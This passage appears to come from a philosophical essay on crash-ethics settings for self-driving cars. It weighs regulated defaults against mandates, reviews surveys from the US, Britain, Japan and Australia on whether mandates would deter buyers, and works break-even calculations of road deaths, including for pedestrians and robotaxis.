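The philosopher Paul Formosa defends a compromise between personal and mandatory settings. The state would require default settings in every car, and users could change them within limits. He draws on research into choice architecture, the study of how the presentation of options affects what people choose. A regulator might, for example, require equal weights in every new car but let owners choose anything from 0.3 to 0.6.

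The compromise relies partly on people's tendency to keep defaults. In an online experiment published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people whether they would donate their organs. When the default was not to donate, 42 per cent agreed to donate, compared with 82 per cent when donating was the default and 79 per cent when people had to choose without a default. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies and found that defaults had a substantial effect on average, though in a few studies they had no effect or backfired.

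Suppose 80 per cent of owners would choose a selfish setting if there were no default, but half of those owners would keep an equal setting if it were the default. In Gogoll and Müller's two-car example, the expected number of deaths is 1 + *s*/2, where *s* is the share of selfish users. The default would therefore reduce expected deaths from 1.4 to 1.2, while a mandate would reduce them to 1. On these assumptions, the state could get half the benefit of a mandate without forcing anyone to accept its setting.

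Owners might change a default crash setting more often than people change their default organ donation status, because an owner who puts her family first has a strong motive to do so. But most owners will never see the setting take effect, so they may forget that it exists. The carmaker would also have a lot of influence. If the salesperson offered to "turn on family protection" when handing over the keys, many buyers would probably say yes, overriding the regulator's default the day they got the car.

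Relying on people to keep a default conflicts with Millar's worry that they may never find out what it does. He would rather have designers require users to turn on each ethically important mode themselves, after learning what it does.

Under the compromise, owners give better-informed consent if the carmaker explains the setting and makes them all choose, but the state then loses much of the default's influence over people who would choose selfishly. If the carmaker says little, more owners keep the default, but partly because they don't know about it.

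Millar's worry seems most serious when the default could kill the owner. If her car might drive her into a wall under an equal setting, she ought to know before she gets in. The worry is less serious when the default only stops her from putting strangers in more danger, since her consent could not justify that anyway. A regulator could require carmakers to explain the default in plain language, with an example in which the passenger dies, even if more people then changed it.

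Formosa's compromise also works better for preselected defaults than for fallback rules. An owner can change a setting she can see, but not the car's response to a situation she has never thought of. The carmaker could ask her how cautious the car should be about unidentified objects, which would cover the child and the box, but there would still be cases that neither of them had thought of.

### When the fallback decides most crashes

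A car could have a prominent ethics setting that rarely affects the outcome of a crash. To use invented figures, suppose a regulator simulates 1,000 unavoidable crashes. In 600 of them, a fallback rule applies because only third parties are at risk or the car cannot identify something important. In the other 400, the car uses the owner's setting, but in 360 of those it makes the same manoeuvre as it would with equal weights. The owner's choice then changes the outcome of 40 crashes, or 4 per cent.

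If the state wrote the fallback and owners could not change it, they would in effect have a mandatory setting in 600 of the 1,000 crashes. That may be a good arrangement, because an owner might care mostly about the 40 crashes in which her own life was weighed against someone else's and be glad to leave the rest to others. But she should know how little she is choosing, so the regulator could require carmakers to publish the share of simulated crashes in which each setting changes what the car does.

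If the state set no fallback, the carmaker would write it. Goodall warns that carmakers could hide a preference for occupants in a complicated neural network, where people might discover it only by analysing years of crash data. Owners are also poorly placed to write the fallback, since it applies where they have expressed no view and the people it endangers are often outside the car. The state is therefore the best candidate when third parties are at risk. An owner travelling alone could still ask for a fallback more generous to strangers, such as one that treated any doubtful object as a child.

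Whoever writes the fallback will have to test how it behaves, not just check that it contains the right values. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that asking the people concerned for their values does not guarantee that a machine behaves correctly. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes a smart home that gives people's safety a value of 10 and having to leave the house a value of −1. Most residents would approve both numbers. But the home also follows a principle that it may never intend a bad consequence, even a minor one. In a fire, it would have to intend that people leave in order to keep them safe. Because leaving counts as a bad consequence, the home does not evacuate them.

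## Whether regulated ethics would put buyers off

A crash rule saves nobody if people refuse to ride in the cars that follow it. Someone can therefore oppose a mandatory setting without taking any view on which crash priorities are right. The argument has four steps:

1. Self-driving cars kill far fewer people than cars with human drivers.
2. If the state fixes the cars' crash priorities, some people who would have bought one will decide not to.
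3. Those people will keep driving themselves.
4. Their driving will cause more deaths than the state's rule prevents.

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) call this a "utility paradox" in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, because a rule meant to minimise deaths would increase them. That prediction could be wrong if the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers, if buyers complain but buy anyway, or if the people who stay away take the bus instead of driving.

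### Six American surveys

The best-known evidence for the second step comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which the journal Science published in 2016. The researchers surveyed 1,928 US residents through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each 25 cents.

| Study | People | What they judged | Result |
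|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Whether a car should kill its passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | The same choice with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy each kind of car, in some cases imagining a relative beside them | With a relative, a median of 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths |
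| 4 | 267 | How to share 100 points among different algorithms | An algorithm that kills the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce such sacrifices | Average agreement stayed below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a car with and without a government rule to minimise deaths | A median of 59 without the rule and 21 with it |

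The sixth study bears most directly on the objection. Participants read about a crash in which the car could sacrifice its passengers, and imagined travelling alone, with a relative or with their own child. Their stated likelihood of buying a car was much lower with regulation (21) than without it (59). These figures measure how likely people felt they were to buy, not the percentage who would. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be both necessary and counterproductive, but add that they measured opinion at the very beginning of a public debate, so it may not last.

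It is less clear whether people objected to the government choosing or to what it chose. The third study suggests they objected to the choice itself. It asked about cars with different priorities, not about government rules, yet people who imagined a relative in the car gave the death-minimising model a median of only 19, about as low as the regulated car in the sixth study. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and different questions. If it holds, the objection counts against Gogoll and Müller's harm-minimising rule more than against mandates in general, and a law requiring every car to brake in its lane might deter hardly anyone.

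People's reluctance also depends on who is in the car. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, notes that in the third study, people who imagined travelling alone slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths. Kahl adds that the average car carries well below 1.5 people, so most drivers travel alone.

Parents may be the most hostile to a rule that saves the most lives, even though it favours cars with more people in them and would sacrifice a family of four only to save five or more pedestrians. People in the third study had little chance to notice this, because its scenarios put ten or twenty pedestrians in front of the car.

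### Britain and Japan

Takaguchi and colleagues put similar questions to 186 people in Britain in spring 2021 and 346 people in Japan the following winter. They asked everyone to imagine that in ten years self-driving cars would be safer than ordinary cars and cost the same. People first rated how likely they were to buy one, from 1 to 7. They then read about three programs, one that would always save the larger group, one that would always save the car's occupants and one that would always save the pedestrians. Later they gave this rating again, supposing that every car had to use the same program.

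| | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of buying, before reading about the programs | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| If every car saved the most lives | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| If every car saved its occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| If every car saved pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |

Each mandate made people less willing to buy a self-driving car. In Britain, 74 per cent were likely to buy one at first, but only 47 per cent were if all cars had to save their occupants, and about the same share if all cars had to save the most lives. In Japan, the share fell from 82 to 60 per cent even under the most popular mandate, which put pedestrians first.

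In Britain, 55 per cent of respondents said every car should save the most lives, while 55 per cent of those in Japan said every car should save pedestrians. When they chose a car for themselves, 46 per cent of the British still wanted the one that saved the most lives, and 57 per cent of the Japanese wanted the one that saved pedestrians. The gap between what people approved of and what they would buy was therefore much smaller than in the American surveys.

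With a young relative mentioned as a frequent passenger, 57 per cent of British respondents wanted the car to save its occupants, up from 23 per cent when no family was mentioned. If the relative would often be on foot, 50 per cent wanted it to save pedestrians, also up from 23 per cent.

Takaguchi and colleagues also asked people to choose between pairs of cars with different programs and prices. They estimated from these choices that the average British respondent would need a discount of about £3,200 to take an occupants-first car over one that saved the most lives, and £10,700 to take a pedestrians-first car. The average Japanese respondent would pay about £4,200 extra for the pedestrians-first car. The £10,700 estimate is uncertain, since no two cars in the experiment differed in price by more than £8,000. Still, these results count against the idea that buyers everywhere will pay to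 put themselves first. The researchers cite a study by Liu and Liu that found the opposite among 580 people in China, who were willing to pay more for a car that saved its occupants.

Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting people choose the setting would sell the most cars. This is probably right, but they did not ask about it directly. Participants gave their first ratings before reading about the three programs, so those ratings measure interest in a car with unspecified ethics rather than in one that lets people choose.

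A better estimate of how many people would buy if they could choose the program counts everyone who would buy under at least one of the three mandates. That gives 77 per cent in Britain and 79 per cent in Japan. On these figures, an occupants-first mandate would deter 39 per cent of those buyers in Britain, and a pedestrians-first mandate would deter 24 per cent of them in Japan.

### Reminding buyers that they also walk

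Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people in the American surveys rejected the death-minimising car because they had imagined themselves only as passengers. They ran three experiments with 300 people each. Some participants read that they were the only passenger in a car heading for ten pedestrians. Others read that they could be the passenger or one of the ten. In the first experiment, each participant divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and a car that would stay on course and kill the pedestrians.

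Participants who imagined being the passenger spent about £20,000 on the car that would swerve and £30,000 on the protective car. Those who imagined they could be in either position spent about £40,000 on the car that would swerve and £10,000 on the protective one. The second experiment gave similar results. In the third, people rated how willing they were to buy each car and to ride in it. Passengers preferred the protective car by about one point on a ten-point scale, while those who might be in either position preferred the car that would swerve by nearly three. Adding a relative to the car made no significant difference to these ratings.

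Martin and colleagues conclude that a utilitarian policy need not delay adoption, and they advise carmakers to remind customers that they are pedestrians too. Their results don't quite show this, because people in the first two experiments had to spend the whole £50,000 and so couldn't refuse to buy a car. In the third, people could have disliked both cars, but the paper gives only the difference between the ratings, which doesn't show whether they did.

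The new wording may also have given people a selfish reason to prefer the car that swerves. Martin and colleagues intended people to imagine even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, but the scenario included no odds. A reader who thought she was equally likely to be any of the eleven people would put her chance of dying at 10/11 if the car stayed on course and 1/11 if it swerved.

A real buyer is not in that position, because when she is on foot, the car that endangers her is almost always somebody else's, and the setting she buys doesn't affect it. The reminder is therefore a poor guide to which setting she would choose for her own car, but a better guide to whether she would accept a mandate, because a mandate also governs the cars she meets as a pedestrian.

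### Leaving it to chance

*People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles* reports a 2021 Australian survey in which Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues asked 516 people to judge six crashes after reading about the legal position in each. Respondents could pick an outcome or let the car choose at random, with every option equally likely. Random choice was the most popular answer in five of the six crashes, with 47 to 58 per cent support. In the other crash, the car could avoid killing anyone by seriously injuring a helmeted motorcyclist, and 42 per cent chose that.

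The people who rejected random choice were not especially keen to protect passengers. If the brakes failed on a mountain road, two-thirds would send the passenger off a cliff to avoid hitting a bystander. When the car had to kill either three passengers or one pedestrian crossing legally, they split about evenly.

In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Rafiee bases a policy on what appear to be the same answers. Under this policy, the car in that last case would hit a tree and kill the three passengers, which is hard to derive from an even split.

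Neither paper has data on whether people would buy the cars, so the survey does not directly support their claim that unpopular settings would deter buyers. But Rafiee and colleagues found that people who said they already owned a partly automated car were about twice as likely as others to choose hitting the bystander on the mountain road (26 per cent against 12 per cent). If the first buyers of self-driving cars resemble these owners, a mandate might be least popular with the customers carmakers need first.

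Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, considers whether randomising whom a car saves could reconcile people's approval of utilitarian cars with their reluctance to buy them. The passenger would keep some chance of surviving. But if a car must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians, a coin toss means 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 expected deaths, compared with one if the car always sacrifices the passenger. Randomising would save lives overall only if it persuaded enough additional people to switch from driving themselves to using self-driving cars.

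### How many buyers can a mandate afford to lose?

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a country would have 100 road deaths a year if people did all the driving. If every car drove itself, there would be 20 under a mandatory rule and 21 under personal settings.

If owners can choose their settings and half of all driving is automated, the toll is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 21 = 60.5. Under the mandate, with a share *m* of driving automated, the toll is 100 − 80*m*, which exceeds 60.5 when *m* is below 39.5 ÷ 80, or about 49.4 per cent. The mandate therefore results in more deaths if it reduces automated driving from 50 per cent to 49.

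Let *H* be the number of deaths if people do all the driving, *M* the number if all driving is automated under the mandate, and *P* the number if it is all automated under personal settings. Deaths are the same under both policies when the mandate reduces automated driving by a fraction (*P* − *M*) ÷ (*H* − *M*) of what it would have been under personal settings. Here that fraction is 1 ÷ 80, or 1.25 per cent, whether automated driving would have made up 10 per cent of all driving or 90.

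| Deaths with human driving | Deaths under a mandate | Deaths under personal settings | Share of automated driving the mandate can lose | Break-even level, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20.1 | 0.125% | 49.9% |
| 100 | 20 | 21 | 1.25% | 49.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 12.5% | 43.8% |
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 91 | 10% | 45% |
| 100 | 90 | 95 | 50% | 25% |

The objection is strongest when self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers and the choice of setting hardly affects the number of deaths. In the first row, forced choices cause one in a hundred of the 20 deaths, and selfish settings increase the deaths from forced choices by half. Losing just one buyer in 800 would then cancel out the lives the mandate saves. If the cars are only a little safer than people, as in the last two rows, a lost buyer matters much less. And if selfish settings made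 self-driving cars as deadly as human drivers, a mandate would cause no extra deaths however many people it put off.

If people in Britain and Japan acted on their survey answers, a mandate would probably lead to more deaths than letting owners choose their own settings. Suppose 100 people would die if everyone drove themselves, and 20 if everyone used self-driving cars under the mandate. If the mandate put off 24 per cent of buyers and they kept driving themselves, about 39 people would die. If it put off 39 per cent, about 51 would die. The mandate would be no worse than personal settings only if at least that many people died under personal settings, but forced choices between victims seem far too rare for an ethics setting to double the number of deaths.

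Bonnefon and colleagues worry mainly about delay. Suppose everybody eventually switches to self-driving cars, but a mandate delays the switch by a year. With the original figures, the delay causes about 80 deaths and the better rule then saves one life a year, so it takes about 80 years of full automation to make up the loss. If personal settings caused 30 deaths a year instead of 21, it would take about eight years.

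A government could avoid much of this by allowing personal settings at first and imposing a mandate once self-driving cars have largely replaced human-driven ones, as Takaguchi and colleagues suggest. By then, few people could avoid the rule by driving themselves. But the government would have to take away a choice that owners were used to, and pedestrians would be exposed to selfish settings in the meantime. A required default that owners could change might also put off fewer buyers than a mandate, though none of these surveys tested such a default.

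### Would people really refuse?

It is easy to say in a survey that you wouldn't buy a hypothetical car. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from surveys like those of Bonnefon and colleagues, which may not reflect the real situation. Buyers also care about price, comfort and size, which the surveys mostly hold constant or leave out, so the crash setting gets far more attention than it would in a real purchase.

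Describing a crash also makes it seem more likely. Someone who has just imagined her car killing her child may not want to buy it, even if the chance of this happening is tiny. But the British and Japanese answers suggest that such descriptions don't put people off self-driving cars altogether. Before reading about the three programs, 74 per cent of the British respondents were likely to buy, and afterwards 77 per cent would buy under at least one mandate. The Japanese figure fell only from 82 to 79 per cent. People seem to have objected to particular programs and not just to the thought of a crash.

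A buyer who understood the risks would have little reason to refuse a self-driving car that follows the state's rule. Suppose her chance of dying on the road each year is 100 in a million if she drives herself, 20 in a million in a self-driving car programmed to protect her first, and 21 in a million in one that follows the rule. If she keeps driving because she dislikes the rule, she avoids the one in a million it adds but accepts a risk 79 in a million higher than in the regulated car.

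The objection therefore holds only if buyers treat a rare danger as a common one. They may well, since plenty of people fear flying more than driving to the airport. But a regulator can try to correct the mistake. Kahl reports that Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan recommended telling the public how safe the cars are overall and how rarely one would sacrifice its passengers.

They also suggested making owners feel virtuous. The Toyota Prius does this with its distinctive shape, which lets drivers show that they care about the environment. This would work better if owners chose their own crash settings. If the law requires every car to minimise deaths, owners can't show their character by having one that does.

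People have also put up with safety rules they disliked. Bonnefon and colleagues mention laws requiring children to be vaccinated before starting school, which some parents oppose. But in the early 1970s, American regulators required new cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress abolished the requirement in 1974. Voters may therefore get an unpopular rule repealed even if they keep buying cars.

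The seat-belt rule also applied to every new car, so a buyer who disliked it couldn't avoid it by choosing another model. A buyer who dislikes a mandatory ethics setting can still choose a car she drives herself. The two cases will be more alike when conventional cars are hard to find.

### The pedestrian's side of the calculation

The break-even calculation treats a pedestrian's death and a driver's death as interchangeable. But a driver who turns down a safer car accepts some of the extra risk herself, while a pedestrian has no say in what anyone buys. Suppose the deaths in the example divide like this:

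| If all driving were | Deaths in cars | Pedestrian deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Automated, with a mandatory rule | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Automated, with personal settings | 9 | 12 | 21 |

If half of driving is automated under personal settings, 39.5 people die in cars and 21 on foot. If a mandate reduces the automated share to 45 per cent, 43.9 die in cars and 20.1 on foot. Overall, 3.5 more people die under the mandate, although fewer pedestrians do. Many of the extra victims would be people who refused a safer car, but some would be their passengers or people in other cars.

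Pedestrians might reasonably ask why they should accept more danger to please those buyers. The philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed this kind of argument using the example of a kidnapper. The kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, and that this child won't be returned unless her parents pay, so they should pay. The parents may have to pay, but the kidnapper can't use this argument to justify his demand, because he is the one who makes the second premise true. A driver who says that a mandate would lead to more deaths because people like her would refuse to buy the cars is in a similar position, though what she threatens is legal and much less wicked.

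A regulator still has to decide what to do about people who will refuse to buy cars under the mandate. In this example, pedestrians do worse under the mandate once the automated share falls below about 41 per cent, because they meet more human drivers. Losing as many buyers as the British or Japanese answers imply would push the share below that level. Pedestrians' lack of consent is therefore a good reason to accept a few extra deaths in cars, but not to insist on a rule that also kills more pedestrians.

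### When the passenger doesn't own the car

Companies such as Waymo own or manage robotaxis (self-driving taxis) and sell rides in them. Riders don't buy the cars, so the objection has to be that a mandate would put off riders or the companies themselves.

Some riders might care about the setting. In the third experiment by Martin and colleagues, people who imagined themselves only as passengers preferred to ride in the protective car by about the same margin as they preferred to buy it. But a rider would first have to find out what the setting was. Few people ask a taxi driver whether he would hit a wall to avoid a pedestrian, and someone who wants to get home will probably care more about the fare and the wait.

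Fear of the technology may deter buyers much more than any particular rule. Kahl cites a survey in which 78 per cent of Americans said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The figure is at least five years old, and trust may have changed since, but people who are afraid that the car will fail to see a lorry are unlikely to be reassured by a passenger-first setting.

Losing a rider may also lead to fewer deaths than losing a buyer. Someone who refuses to buy a self-driving car will probably drive, but someone who refuses a robotaxi may take a train. If half of the lost robotaxi travel goes to human-driven cars and half to trains, which cause almost no deaths, the alternative to the robotaxi causes 50 deaths on the original scale instead of 100. The mandate can then put off 1 ÷ 30 of riders, or about 3.3 per cent, before it increases total deaths. That is still a small share, but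 it is more than twice the 1.25 per cent for buyers.

A company that runs thousands of robotaxis has different concerns from a parent choosing a family car, because its own safety isn't at stake in a crash. It may welcome a rule that specifies how to program the cars, particularly if following the rule helps protect it in court. Without a rule, companies might compete by promising to put their riders first, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma, this time among companies instead of individual owners.

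Robotaxi companies also need people who never ride in their cars to tolerate them. The 2016 outcry over Mercedes was against a setting that put the car's occupants first. If residents believed that robotaxis treated them as expendable, they might press their city to keep the cars out. A mandate that reassured them could therefore put more self-driving cars on the road.

The original objection still applies wherever people continue to buy their own cars. This will probably include much of the countryside, where a taxi company would struggle to keep a car within ten minutes of every house.
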